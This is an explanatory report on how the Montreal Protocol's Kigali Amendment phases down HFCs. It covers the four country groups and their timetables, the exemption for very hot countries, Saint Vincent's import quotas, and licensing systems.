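According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties' decision gave the easier developed-country timetable to Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. It put ten developing countries in Group 2: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Every other country follows the ordinary timetable for its category, so Brazil, China and Nigeria are in Group 1, and Canada and Japan are in the main developed group. Azerbaijan is also in the main developed group unless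 the parties add it to the five former Soviet states with the easier timetable.

No formula determines who is on either list. Article 5 status, by contrast, depends on how much of the older chemicals a country consumed when it joined, often decades ago, and the results can look odd today. The United Arab Emirates has a developing country's timetable, although it receives no money from the Multilateral Fund, as Carvalho, Maranion and Walter-Terrinoni (2024) point out in *2024 Progress Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*. Tajikistan, which is far poorer, has a developed country's timetable.

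### How much each group may consume

In 2035, most developed countries and the five former Soviet states can consume up to 20 per cent of their baselines, Group 1 countries 70 per cent and Group 2 countries 90 per cent. Comparing the limits in a single year can be misleading because the steps come at different dates. By 2047, for instance, Group 2's limit is lower than Group 1's. For a better comparison, the table adds up the annual limits from 2028 to 2050 in "baseline-years". One baseline-year is the amount that a country could consume in one year at 100 per cent of its baseline.

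| Group | Annual limits, 2028–2050 | Baseline-years |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 0.60 + (5 × 0.30) + (2 × 0.20) + (15 × 0.15) | 4.75 |
| Five former Soviet states | 0.65 + (5 × 0.30) + (2 × 0.20) + (15 × 0.15) | 4.80 |
| Group 1 | 1.00 + (6 × 0.90) + (5 × 0.70) + (5 × 0.50) + (6 × 0.20) | 13.60 |
| Group 2 | (4 × 1.00) + (5 × 0.90) + (5 × 0.80) + (5 × 0.70) + (4 × 0.15) | 16.60 |

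Over these 23 years, a Group 2 country may consume three and a half times as much, relative to its baseline, as most developed countries, and 22 per cent more than a Group 1 country. Group 2's final limit is stricter than Group 1's, but only by 5 per cent of baseline a year, so after 2050 a Group 1 country's total allowance would take until 2110 to catch up.

The table starts in 2028, so it leaves out the nine years when most developed countries had limits and Group 2 had none. Baseline-years are also a poor measure of fairness between countries. They don't measure tonnes per person, so a country with a tiny baseline gets little gas even at 100 per cent. They don't measure the effort a limit requires either, because developing countries' baselines include a much larger HCFC allowance.

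The five former Soviet states have already had most of their advantage in percentages. Their annual limits for 2020 to 2028, as percentages of baseline, add up to 75 points more than those of other developed countries. Almost half of that difference came in 2024, when their limit was still 95 per cent and the others' had dropped to 60. From 2029 the percentages are identical. If the parties added Azerbaijan to the list now, it would gain five percentage points a year until the end of 2028. It would gain more from the larger HCFC share in its baseline, which would raise every later limit too.

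The Group 1 country in the worked example, with its baseline of 587,050 tonnes CO2-equivalent, would have these limits:

| Years | Percentage of baseline | Limit (tonnes CO2-equivalent) | Compared with consumption in 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–28 | 100% | 587,050 | +67% |
| 2029–34 | 90% | 528,345 | +50% |
| 2035–39 | 70% | 410,935 | +17% |
| 2040–44 | 50% | 293,525 | −17% |
| From 2045 | 20% | 117,410 | −67% |

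The country consumed 200 tonnes of refrigerant a year in 2020–22, with an average GWP of about 1,760. To consume 200 tonnes of HFCs in 2045, it would have to cut the average to 587. Even using only HFC-32, which has a GWP of 675, would exceed that, so some of the country's cooling will have to run on substances with a much lower GWP, such as propane. If its demand for cooling grows, it will need more of them.

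### Steps instead of a smooth line

The limits fall in steps rather than a little every year. Neither the amendment nor decision XXVIII/2 explains why, but the practical advantages are fairly clear. A factory converts a production line once, not by 4 per cent a year. A government can issue similar import quotas for several years running, and the Multilateral Fund can pay for a national plan with one target, such as the 10 per cent cut that Group 1 countries must make by 2029. Steps also suit countries that compile their records slowly. Zambia needed many months to find out that it had complied in 2024, and if its limit had fallen in the meantime, it would have been planning for 2025 with the wrong figures.

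A stepped timetable can allow more or less in total than a straight-line decline, depending on when the large cuts come. For Group 2, a straight line would run from 100 per cent of the baseline in 2031, the last year of the first limit, to 15 per cent in 2047, the first year of the final limit. The limits for the fifteen years in between would add up to 8.6 times the annual baseline, whereas the actual steps allow 12 times. Over the equivalent period, Group 1's steps allow 11.4 times its annual baseline, against 9.6 on a straight line. For most developed countries, the steps are stricter than a straight line, allowing 4.9 times the annual baseline against 6.3, because the largest cuts come early.

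Group 2's large cut comes at the end. On 1 January 2047 the limit falls from 70 per cent of the baseline to 15, so a country using its full allowance would have to cut consumption by 79 per cent in a single year. The next largest step in any timetable, Group 1's final one in 2045, is a 60 per cent cut. Air conditioners that need HFCs for repairs in 2046 will still need them in 2047, so governments in Group 2 will have to reduce demand years before the treaty requires it. Those that don't will have a strong reason to ask for more time.

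### Why there are four groups

The Montreal Protocol normally gives developing countries later dates. Dividing both developed and developing countries into two groups was new, according to a July 2026 draft of the Ozone Secretariat's anniversary briefing. Group 2 got its own timetable because some of the alternatives available in 2016 worked less well at high temperatures, and negotiators expected better ones to take time. The Secretariat's only explanation for the separate timetable for the five former Soviet states is that their circumstances were different.

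Hot climates are a poor explanation for which countries are in Group 2. The parties had a temperature test, but they used it for the separate exemption for air conditioners in very hot countries. Of the 34 countries on the exemption's list, 25 are in Group 1, including Mali, Niger and Sudan. India is in Group 2 and does not meet the test, although Carvalho and colleagues note that parts of the country get just as hot.

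This mismatch supports the complaint that named lists reward bargaining. If a country's timetable depends on a list, its diplomats have a reason to hold out for a place on it, and large countries can do so more effectively than small ones. Mali has the climate that supposedly justifies a later start, but it has had a limit since 2024, while India and Saudi Arabia have none until 2028. The later dates didn't secure quick ratification either. By April 2024, more than seven years after Kigali, only two of the ten countries, India and the Emirates, had ratified.

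One reply is that a rule would have been looser. If the parties had given the late timetable to every country that met the temperature test, 25 more countries would have qualified and only India would have dropped out. The list kept the concession to ten countries and settled the matter in one night. A threshold for income or consumption would have given governments another figure to dispute, as they now dispute baselines. India might also have refused to agree without its place in Group 2. Nobody can test that, but an amendment without India would have left out one of the largest future markets for air conditioners.

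These replies justify using a list better than they justify the choice of countries on it. The parties could have listed the ten countries with the strongest technical case, but nothing in the 2024 expert review suggests that they did.

### New equipment in the years before a limit

Starting late also adds to later demand for HFCs. The first limit for developed countries took effect in 2019, 13 years before the first cut for Group 2 in 2032. In those years, Group 2 countries can install a great many HFC air conditioners, each of which creates demand for repair gas long afterwards. Most developing countries face a milder version of this problem, because their freeze started in 2024 at a generous level and their first cut comes in 2029.

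The parties anticipated part of this problem and limited funding to discourage new HFC factories. Under decision XXVIII/2, the Multilateral Fund does not pay to convert manufacturing capacity added after 1 January 2020 in Group 1 countries or after 1 January 2024 in Group 2 countries. A company that opened an HFC air-conditioner line in Pakistan in 2025 will have to convert it at its own expense.

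The deterrent does not affect equipment buyers, importers or anyone in the United Arab Emirates, which gets no Fund money. The parties also agreed that the Fund would pay companies that switched from HCFCs to high-GWP HFCs at their own expense before 2025 and later had to switch again. This is fair to companies that had few alternatives at the time, but it also made it cheaper to switch to HFCs first.

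A second argument for late starts is that developing countries are still phasing out HCFCs and should not have to do two conversions at once. They must finish most of the HCFC phase-out by 2030, and Group 2's first HFC cut follows two years later. However, an earlier HFC limit would have given companies a reason to skip HFCs and go directly from HCFCs to something better. The parties recognized this in their decision, which recorded a preference for avoiding the move to high-GWP HFCs but promised flexibility where no proven and affordable alternative existed. Which argument is stronger depends on how many good alternatives a factory owner had in, for example, 2018. This varied by product, since switching to isobutane was easy for refrigerators but large air conditioners had no such easy choice.

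Trade has probably limited the damage as much as any rule has. Most Group 2 countries make their own cooling equipment. Carvalho and colleagues report that some export a significant part of it and have to meet the importing countries' requirements. Isobutane is already widespread in domestic refrigerators in most of Group 2, and HFC-32 is becoming more common in air conditioners. Local buyers don't always benefit, since a factory can make one model for Europe and a cheaper one for the home market.

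### How the parties can change a timetable

The parties can change the percentages by adjustment under Article 2, paragraph 9 of the Protocol. The Secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it, and the parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. This must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting, so neither group can impose a timetable on the other.

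Once the parties adopt an adjustment, it binds all of them, including any that voted against it. It takes effect six months after the UN notifies governments, unless the parties choose a different date. The negotiators made sure that this power would cover developing countries' HFC limits by making both of those timetables "subject to any adjustments" to the control measures. The parties can use an adjustment to bring a cut forward or make it deeper, but to control a new family of gases, such as HFOs, they would need another amendment, which each country would have to ratify.

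In 2007 the parties used the adjustment procedure to move the HCFC phase-out for developing countries from 2040 to 2030. Environmental groups would now like a similar change for HFCs. *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026), written for the American campaign group Natural Resources Defense Council, urges governments to start considering ways to strengthen the phase-down and speed up the move to climate-safe cooling.

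The European Union's record suggests that rich countries could cut HFCs faster than the amendment requires. By 2024 the EU had cut consumption by 72 per cent from its baseline, according to the Ozone Secretariat's draft briefing, while the amendment required 40 per cent. It plans to reach 88 per cent by 2027, which would put it below the final limit nine years early. The EU had a head start, since its first law on these gases dates from 2006. Its member states may also pool their limits under the treaty, so larger cuts in one can make up for smaller cuts in another. The record is weaker evidence about countries with small budgets and few trained technicians.

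The parties can use regular expert reviews to reconsider the timetables. In decision XXVIII/2, they asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) to review alternatives to HFCs in 2022 and every five years after that. The next review is due in 2027, two years before the limits fall for every country outside Group 2.

In the 2022 review, the Panel found that lower-GWP alternatives existed for most refrigeration and air conditioning, though some developing countries had trouble getting them. For several major uses, alternatives with a GWP below 10 were widely available. It was harder to switch to lower-GWP alternatives in refrigerated transport and in ultra-cold freezers, such as those that keep vaccines at −70°C, which can use a blend with a GWP of 13,396. Both use little HFC compared with air conditioning, so governments can let them continue while cutting HFC use elsewhere. They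 are therefore a weak reason to change a national timetable.

### The possible two-year delay for Group 2

In 2016 the parties made one more concession to Group 2 countries. They asked the Panel to review the technology four or five years before 2028, so that they could consider giving these countries two more years to comply with the freeze, to address "growth above a certain threshold in relevant sectors". They did not define the threshold or the sectors, or promise a deferral.

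Deferring the freeze from 2028 to 2030 would help only countries whose consumption was growing fast. Suppose the country in the worked example belonged to Group 2 and had the same figures for 2024–26. If its HFC use grew by 10 per cent a year from 2025, it would not exceed the baseline until 2031, and the deferral would make no difference. At 15 per cent a year, it would exceed the baseline in 2029, and the deferral would spare it one year of non-compliance. A country with fewer HCFCs in its baseline would reach the limit sooner and gain more from the deferral.

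The Panel presented its review in July 2024. Its working group, led by Carvalho and colleagues, compared Group 2 with other developing countries on six criteria that the parties had agreed earlier: whether alternatives were commercially available, environmentally sound, economically viable, safe in dense cities, easy to service and technically proven. Group 2 differed only on the last criterion, and engineering was not the main reason. Local manufacturers or customers might resist refrigerants that work in developed countries because safety tests, spare parts or training are missing, or because the gases are flammable or toxic.

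The working group did not assess whether Group 2 countries could meet their limits, and it left any change of timetable to the parties. It also did not set the missing growth threshold. The review therefore offers little support for a deferral, but it does not show that the countries can comply on time.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that at the July 2024 meeting, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain objected that the review did not always reflect conditions in countries where summer temperatures can pass 50°C. Members of the Panel acknowledged that they had worked with little time and limited commercial information, but maintained that the technology was feasible and available in all markets, and that other developing countries had the same difficulties.

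The Gulf states are right that a hotter climate can make propane harder to use, because a room may need a more powerful air conditioner and safety rules limit how much flammable gas a machine can contain. But a country can meet a freeze without propane, holding its total steady for years by moving from R-410A to HFC-32, which has about a third of the GWP and is already spreading in Group 2. The Gulf states' argument will be more persuasive in the 2040s, when they have to prepare for the drop to 15 per cent.

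India and Bahrain then proposed a draft decision, with Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia as co-sponsors. According to the Panel, the last three had not yet ratified the amendment. The sponsors wanted the Panel to report every year on alternatives for Group 2, including supply problems, costs and ways to make the transition. The draft was titled "possible compliance deferral", but it did not grant a deferral or ask for one. Other delegates questioned whether the title matched the contents, and some argued that the Panel already supplied much of the information the sponsors wanted.

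The parties settled the text that November, after four days of talks in a smaller group, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024). The final version, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/10*, no longer contains the word "deferral". The parties noted that demand for cooling equipment could be considerable in several Group 2 countries. They asked the Panel for a single update on barriers to adoption, safety standards, supply chains, possible solutions and costs, as part of its 2026 assessment, a larger report that it produces every four years. They tied the update to preparing "for the hydrofluorocarbon freeze", which suggests that they were still planning for it.

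As of late 2026, the freeze is still due on 1 January 2028. The Ozone Secretariat's October briefing gives 2028 as the start of Group 2's limits, and the Secretariat does not list a deferral among the main outcomes for the November meeting in Kigali. The Group 2 update is separate from the Panel's annual report, TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026), whose four volumes deal with technical progress, the Multilateral Fund's needs and HFC-23. Canada had pointed out in 2024 that the parties would not consider the 2026 assessment until 2027.

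That leaves one year, 2027, when the parties will have the update, the next five-yearly review and, for the first time, baselines for Group 2, whose last baseline year ends in December 2026. Until those baselines exist, nobody can tell how far each country is from its limit, and therefore which countries would need a delay. The working group that prepares decisions will have less time, because the parties agreed to shorten its 2027 meeting from five days to four as a trial.

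A formal adjustment would have to be proposed at least six months before the 2027 Meeting of the Parties, and by default it would take effect only in 2028, after the freeze had begun. A decision not to pursue breaches would be quicker. It might even come after the freeze begins, because governments won't report their 2028 consumption until 2029 and the Implementation Committee cannot take up a case before then. Group 2 countries therefore have more time to ask for a deferral than the freeze date suggests, but factories and importers that wait for one are taking a risk.

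### Early results

Before the first limits for developing countries took effect, forecasts were pessimistic. Refindustry's *47 countries are not likely to meet the HFC freeze in 2024* (2020), a trade press article, included an analysis of eleven Group 1 countries in Europe and Central Asia. Ten of them would exceed the freeze in 2024 if their HFC use grew by 10 per cent a year. The forecast assumed that governments would do nothing new, but many then introduced licences, quotas and bans. The Ozone Secretariat's draft briefing records that almost all Group 1 countries met the freeze, and that all developed countries but one met their first targets. The exceptions include the countries that EIA counted above their baselines.

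World HFC consumption fell after its 2023 peak, as the limit for most developed countries dropped from 90 to 60 per cent of baseline. In developing countries consumption peaked in 2022, two years before Group 1's freeze and seven years before its first cut. The Secretariat calls this a significant achievement, and it does show that growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year was not inevitable. But 2022 was the last year in which extra consumption raised a Group 1 country's baseline, so some traders may have bought more than they needed that year and sold from stock afterwards. If so, actual use fell less in 2023 than the consumption figures suggest. The figures for 2025 and 2026 should help to settle this, because stocks run out and Group 1's imports will rise again if stocks explain much of the decline.

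## The exemption for very hot countries

A very hot country that gives notice in advance can leave some HFCs out of its annual total, but only those for certain air conditioners. Eight countries gave notice, and all eight had withdrawn by September 2025.

### Why heat matters

An air conditioner cools a room by releasing the room's heat outdoors, which becomes harder as the outdoor air gets hotter. *Approaches to Structuring a High Ambient Temperature Exemption* (Seidel, Huang and Andersen, 2016) explains that in extreme heat the machine has more cooling to do but loses capacity and efficiency. Pressures and temperatures inside it also rise, which can make it less reliable. In 2016, manufacturers had not yet shown that air conditioners using substitutes for HFCs would work well enough in such heat.

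The doubts concerned fairly few products. In household refrigerators, isobutane already worked better than HFC-134a in hot weather. Seidel and colleagues considered substitutes proven for car air conditioning, large supermarket systems and the chillers that cool big buildings. The main uncertainty was over air conditioners that release heat straight into the outdoor air. UN agencies were testing prototypes of these at 50°C, with a two-hour endurance run at 52°C. Seidel and colleagues recommended a narrow exemption for such equipment. Only developing countries could apply for it, and they would have to reapply every two to five years.

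### How a country qualifies

The parties largely followed this advice in decision XXVIII/2, published by the Ozone Secretariat. To apply the temperature test, an official averages each month's daily highest temperatures across the whole country and counts the months above 35°C. The country must average at least two such months a year over ten consecutive years. A country with three hot months in each of five years and one in each of the other five passes with an average of exactly two, while a country with two hot months in each of nine years and one in the tenth fails with an average of 1.9.

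The test averages temperatures over land area, so an empty desert counts as much as a city of the same size. This helps Algeria qualify, because the Sahara covers most of the country even though most people live near the cooler coast. Averaging by area probably also explains why India does not qualify, since its mountains and milder regions offset its very hot plains.

Seidel and colleagues had suggested three other ways to define "hot". Negotiators could have added up how far daily average temperatures exceeded a threshold, used engineers' climate zones, which account for humidity, or counted the days in major cities above a set temperature, such as the 46°C at which manufacturers test equipment for hot markets. The parties' test is closest to the last option, but it uses a lower temperature and national averages.

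The country must also be one of the 34 that the parties listed. The list overlaps with Group 2, the ten developing countries with the latest timetable:

| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| On the exemption list and in Group 2 | Bahrain, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| On the exemption list and in Group 1 | West Africa: Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Mali, Mauritania, Niger, Nigeria, Senegal, Togo. Elsewhere in Africa: Algeria, Central African Republic, Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Libya, Sudan, Tunisia. Asia: Jordan, Syria, Turkmenistan |
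| In Group 2 only | India |

Membership of Group 2 delays the limits for all of a country's HFCs, and the country does not have to ask. The exemption does not delay any limits. Mali's freeze began in 2024 whether or not it used the exemption, which would only have removed the gas for some air conditioners from its total. People often confuse the two. *Looking back on 2025*, by the International Institute of Refrigeration (IIR), describes the exemption as a delay of the freeze, and the Ozone Secretariat's draft anniversary briefing calls the Group 2 countries "high-ambient-temperature countries".

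The exemption applies to three kinds of air conditioner: multi-split systems, in which one outdoor unit serves several indoor units; split systems that distribute air through ducts; and self-contained commercial units with ducts. It does not cover ordinary home air conditioners, which have one outdoor unit and one indoor unit.

Finally, the government must notify the Ozone Secretariat at least a year before its freeze, and again every four years if it wants to continue. These dates follow from the decision:

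| Step | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last day to give notice | 1 January 2023 | 1 January 2027 |
| First term | 2024–27 | 2028–31 |
| First expert review of the equipment list | 2028 | 2032 |

In the expert review, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and outside specialists in hot climates consider whether suitable substitutes exist and recommend changes to the list. The parties have until the following year to review whether anyone still needs an extension. The sequence is awkward because the first exemption term ends before the expert review is due to start. The parties promised a fast renewal process for equipment with no feasible substitute, but so far nobody has needed it.

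### Changes from the draft

An earlier draft, the Ozone Secretariat's *High-ambient temperature exemption*, has the same temperature test, equipment and list of 34 countries as the final text, so negotiators had settled most of the design before adoption. The draft rule required only that a country meet the temperature test and give notice. The final rule makes it clearer who qualifies by also requiring the country to be on the list. A country that warms enough to pass the test but is not on the list will have to persuade the other parties to add it.

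The draft also placed the exemption in Article 2J, which sets developed countries' limits, and allowed it to begin with a freeze "or other initial control obligation". The final exemption is in Article 5, paragraph 8 qua (g), according to UNIDO (2023), the UN's industrial development agency. It begins with the freeze, which only developing countries have. These changes make no practical difference at present, since all 34 countries are developing countries under the Protocol.

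### What the exemption is worth

Suppose the country in the worked example, with a limit of 587,050 tonnes CO2-equivalent, consumed 620,000 tonnes in 2024, which is 32,950 tonnes over the limit. If 20 tonnes of its R-410A went into the three kinds of air conditioner, the exemption would remove 41,750 tonnes CO2-equivalent, bringing the country's total down to 578,250 tonnes and into compliance. If it had consumed only 400,000 tonnes, it would have complied without the exemption.

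A government that uses the exemption must report the exempt gas separately. On the forms in the Ozone Secretariat's *Reporting on consumption and production under the exemption for high-ambient-temperature parties*, it enters the tonnes of each gas that went into each kind of equipment. Only new gas for use within the country qualifies, and the import form covers only bulk gas for servicing.

This is harder than ordinary reporting. A technician can put the same cylinder of R-410A into a multi-split system, which is exempt, or a single-room air conditioner, which is not. A customs officer cannot tell which one it will go into, so the government has to find out how the gas was used after it was imported. The other consumption rules don't require this, and many of the listed countries already struggle to keep accurate import records.

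The exemption for hot countries is also oddly timed, because it starts with the freeze, when a country's limit is at its highest. Seidel and colleagues divide the Protocol's earlier exemptions into two types. Some exclude a use, such as feedstock, from the controls from the beginning. Others start at the end of a phase-out, when the permitted quantity has fallen to zero and a few users still have no substitute.

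### Eight notices and eight withdrawals

The Ozone Secretariat's *Notification of intention to use the HAT exemption* lists eight countries, all in Group 1, with the dates they withdrew and any reasons they gave.

| Country | Withdrew | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Gambia | 18 July 2024 | None |
| Benin | 15 August 2024 | Preparation of its national HFC plan showed that it would not need the exemption |
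| Senegal | 6 September 2024 | It had developed its plan and wanted funding to carry it out |
| Chad | 23 September 2024 | None |
| Nigeria | 24 October 2024 | It had considered what the exemption would mean for the approval of its plan |
| Egypt | 6 December 2024 | None |
| Eritrea | 1 August 2025 | None, except that it would not use the exemption while carrying out its plan |
| Guinea-Bissau | 12 September 2025 | None |

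Only Senegal mentioned money directly. Decision XXVIII/2 bars the Multilateral Fund from paying for reductions in exempt gas while the exemption lasts. Donors had reason to want this rule, because without it they might pay a country to cut HFCs that it was free to keep using. Nigeria's reason probably also concerns money, since the Fund's executive committee approves the national plans. For the other countries, apart from Benin, a financial motive is only a guess.

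The funding a country loses by keeping the exemption could be modest. By May 2025, Senegal's ongoing HFC projects had $537,665 in approved funding, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Senegal would not necessarily have lost all of it by keeping the exemption, because the rule withholds funding only for the exempt gas. A country could in principle exempt its multi-split systems and still get money to replace HFCs in its refrigerators.

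Seidel and colleagues had suggested a more lenient arrangement. During the exemption, the Fund would help remove obstacles to the safe use of substitutes, and afterwards it would pay for the conversion. That might have made the exemption more attractive, but it would also have given countries less reason to leave it.

Benin explained instead that, while preparing its plan, it found it did not need the exemption. Other countries may have found the same, because most developing countries have generous baselines and can meet the freeze without exempting anything.

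The notice deadline fits this explanation. Group 1 countries had to give notice by 1 January 2023, the day after their last baseline year ended. They could not yet have compiled that year's figures, so they did not know what their limits would be or whether they would exceed them in 2024. A cautious government would give notice and decide later. On that view, the eight countries gave notice in case they needed the exemption, rather than because they expected to need it.

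The most likely explanation for the countries' formal withdrawal is that their generous limits left them little use for the exemption, so even a small loss of funding was enough reason to give it up. Generous limits alone don't explain the withdrawal, because a country could have kept an exemption it didn't need. Withdrawing makes more sense if keeping the exemption had some disadvantage, such as less funding or extra reporting.

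Better substitutes are a less convincing explanation. None of the eight countries cited them, and the Ozone Secretariat's draft briefing still lists performance in very hot conditions among the remaining barriers for air conditioning. HFC-32 and R-454B, a blend with a lower GWP than R-410A, are now prominent choices for new ducted and packaged machines. But a government that gets its exemption for repair gas is mainly concerned with existing machines, and new models don't reduce the need for that gas until people replace the old ones.

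Mali might have used the exemption, but it never gave notice. EIA points out that it has no approved national plan, and in 2024 it reported consuming more than four times its limit. The exemption would probably not have brought Mali within its limit, because that would have required more than three-quarters of its HFCs to go into the three exempt kinds of air conditioner.

Group 1 countries may want the exemption more in the 2030s, when their limits fall to 70 per cent of baseline, but they might not be able to get it. The parties required notice before the freeze and further notices to extend an exemption, but made no rule for a country that missed the first deadline or withdrew. The Central African Republic and Mauritania, both on the list, joined the amendment in 2025, more than two years after the deadline. The IIR treats them as able to request the exemption, but on a strict reading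 they are too late. The parties could settle this with a new decision.

### Group 2's deadline

Group 2 countries have until 1 January 2027 to give notice, and the Ozone Secretariat had recorded none as of May 2026. They face the same problem as Group 1 did, because their last baseline year ends the day before the deadline. The eight earlier cases suggest that they could give notice now and withdraw it if the figures show that they don't need the exemption.

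The United Arab Emirates has the least to lose by using the exemption, because it does not ask the Fund for money. If it does not use the exemption, the reason must be something other than funding. It may not need one, because the very high consumption it reported for 2024 may give it enough room under its limit.

Some hot countries have not joined the amendment despite the exemption. Besides Iran, Iraq and Qatar, three African countries on the list (Algeria, Libya and Sudan) had not ratified by November 2026, according to allAfrica.

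### Leniency on HCFC-22

The exemption also came with a concession on HCFCs. Developing countries' HCFC limit halved in 2025, while some hot countries still relied on HCFC-22 for air conditioning. For 2025 and 2026, a country using the exemption could ask the Implementation Committee to postpone its case if it exceeded its HCFC limit. The excess had to come from HCFC-22 used in the three listed kinds of air conditioner, and the country had to be following the HCFC timetable for everything else.

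The parties set a precedent in 2003, when they told the committee to postpone cases against several countries that depended on methyl bromide, a fumigant, for a use with no substitute. Seidel and colleagues note that the postponement was to last until two years after the experts found that a substitute was available.

Hardly any country could benefit from the HCFC-22 version. Six of the eight countries had withdrawn before 2025, and Eritrea and Guinea-Bissau withdrew that year. Group 2 countries could not qualify because their exemption is not available until January 2028, a year after the concession ends.

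The parties were supposed to consider by 2026 whether to extend the concession for two more years. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) covers the July session that prepares the annual meeting. The agenda in the report has no item on an extension, and the Ozone Secretariat does not mention one among the main outcomes of the November meeting in Kigali. The concession will therefore probably lapse at the end of 2026.

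### Essential and critical uses

The parties kept the hot-country exemption separate from two older ones, for essential and critical uses. For most ozone-depleting chemicals, a government could apply each year for a specific quantity to cover a use the parties agreed was essential. Methyl bromide had its own "critical use" exemption with different criteria. In an emergency, the Secretariat could approve up to 20 tonnes of an ozone-depleting chemical for an essential use without waiting for the next annual meeting.

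In 2016 the parties agreed to allow exemptions for HFC uses they approve, but none exists yet. They also agreed to consider in 2029 how these exemptions should work, including whether one approval could last several years. Medical inhalers and aircraft fire-suppression systems are plausible candidates because substitutes are still difficult to introduce.

The case for these exemptions is weaker than it was for CFCs, because the HFC limits never fall to zero. A government can reserve the last 15 or 20 per cent of its baseline for inhalers and aircraft if it cuts HFCs elsewhere. It may still prefer an exemption, so that it doesn't have to choose between those uses and servicing old air conditioners. Developed countries will probably face that choice first, because their limit halves in 2029.

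## Licensing imports and exports, and reporting the data

The treaty's limits apply to countries, but companies import the gas. Each government therefore has to decide how much each company may import, check shipments at the border and add up the total afterwards. The treaty requires a licensing system and an annual report, and leaves most of the rest to each government.

### What a country has to set up

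The parties added Article 4B, on licensing, to the Montreal Protocol in 1997. They wanted licences to help governments collect the data they must report and to help prevent illegal trade, according to an October 2025 briefing (EIA, 2025).

The Kigali Amendment extends the article to HFCs in a new paragraph, 2 bis. The Ozone Secretariat's text requires each party to license imports and exports of new, used, recycled and reclaimed HFCs. Recycled gas has had a basic cleaning, while reclaimed gas has been restored to roughly the quality of new gas. If used gas needed no licence, an importer could avoid the system by describing new gas as used.

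The deadline was 1 January 2019 or, for a country that joined later, three months after the amendment took effect there. Developing countries that weren't ready could wait until 1 January 2021. That extension has expired, so a country that joins now has only the three months.

Paragraph 2 bis does not mention quotas, so each government decides whether to combine licences with a cap. Mexico, for example, is capping its imports of these gases, according to *Mexico Eliminates 88% of Consumption of Substances That Damage the Ozone Layer* (Monroy, 2026).

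### From a national limit to a shipment

Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, the Caribbean state that exceeded its limit in 2024, has changed its import quota twice in two years. Its treaty limit is 25,280 tonnes CO2-equivalent, but according to the Ozone Secretariat, its plan of action allows up to 36,002 tonnes for 2026. A government can enforce such a cap by giving each importer a share, often based on past imports, and deducting every shipment from it. The table shows how this works for an imaginary importer with half the market.

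| Step | Calculation | Tonnes CO2-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| National cap for 2026 | From the plan of action | 36,002 |
| Importer's quota | 50% of the cap | 18,001 |
| Licence for one shipment | 200 cylinders × 10 kg of HFC-134a × 1,430 | 2,860 |
| Quota left for the rest of the year | 18,001 − 2,860 | 15,141 |

When the ship arrives, a customs officer compares the licence with the shipping papers and, if the right instrument is available, tests what is in the cylinders. The importer reports the amount that arrived, which may be less than the licence allowed. After the year ends, the government adds up all the imports for its report to the Secretariat.

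Some governments issue a licence for a period instead. The importer in the example would get one licence for 18,001 tonnes and show it with every shipment. This saves paperwork, but it works only if customs officers keep a running total across all ports. Otherwise the importer could bring 12,000 tonnes through one port and 12,000 through another, and neither office would notice that the total exceeded the licence.

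### Saint Vincent's two quotas

In January 2025 Saint Vincent restricted imports to roughly 14,700 tonnes, about 68 per cent below the previous year's consumption. It consumed 17,599 tonnes, more than it had planned, but could have imported 44 per cent more gas and stayed within its limit. Technicians were short of gas for repairs at the time.

The 2026 quota of 36,002 tonnes is 42 per cent above the treaty limit. The country can't offset this with the 7,681 tonnes it left unused in 2025, because the limit applies to each year separately. Even if it could, its total for the two years would be about 3,000 tonnes over the combined limit.

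The Implementation Committee was willing to accept a temporary excess, but both it and the Meeting of the Parties rejected Saint Vincent's first plan, which would have restored compliance only in 2035, as too slow. In its revised plan, the country promises to comply from 2027. In July 2026 the committee sent the parties a draft decision that would keep the country in good standing, and eligible for aid, as long as it follows the plan. The draft also includes a warning that the parties may consider stopping the country's supply of HFCs if it fails to do so.

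Under the plan, Saint Vincent will have to cut consumption by 30 per cent in 2027 if it uses its whole cap in 2026, and its limit then falls to 22,752 tonnes in 2029. Import licences can enforce the cut but can't reduce the demand for repairs. The government also plans to train technicians and either ban equipment that uses high-GWP HFCs or gradually reduce imports of it. The equipment measure is probably more important, because the gas inside a new machine doesn't count towards the limit but the gas used to repair it later does.

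A government can also suspend its own controls. In November 2023 Israel issued an emergency order that lifted import limits on HCFCs for defence and essential medical uses during the war. Its HCFC consumption in 2024 was 4.33 tonnes, weighted by ozone-depleting power, against a limit of 1.60. The order expired in October 2025, and consumption for that year was 0.47 tonnes. Israel exceeded its limit because the government put other needs first, not because its licensing system failed, so better paperwork would not have prevented it.

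### How many countries have a working system

Of the 173 parties that had ratified the amendment by 18 July 2026, 167 had reported a licensing system for HFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Three of the other six (Azerbaijan, Haiti and Pakistan) were still within their deadlines.

The three late countries were the Central African Republic, Djibouti and San Marino. Djibouti had a draft decree, but its approval stalled during a presidential campaign and a change of government. San Marino's deadline was 18 July 2021. The parties had invited it to send someone to the July meeting, but it did not reply, even though the official who receives the Secretariat's messages reports the country's data every year. The committee has asked the Secretariat to look for other ways to make contact, possibly through a third party. San Marino is tiny, so little gas is involved, but the case shows that the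 committee has few ways to deal with a country that ignores it.

The figure of 167 says little about how well the systems work. EIA summarises a 2025 review in which the Ozone Secretariat looked at 100 licensing systems:

| Feature | Systems out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | 79 |
| An explicit licence requirement for exports | 70 |
| A licence for each shipment | 29 |
| A fully electronic system that connects to customs clearance | 25 |
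| Control of goods in transit | About 25 |

Article 4B requires licences for exports, but 30 of the 100 systems had no explicit mention of them. Some countries may do more in practice than the review found.

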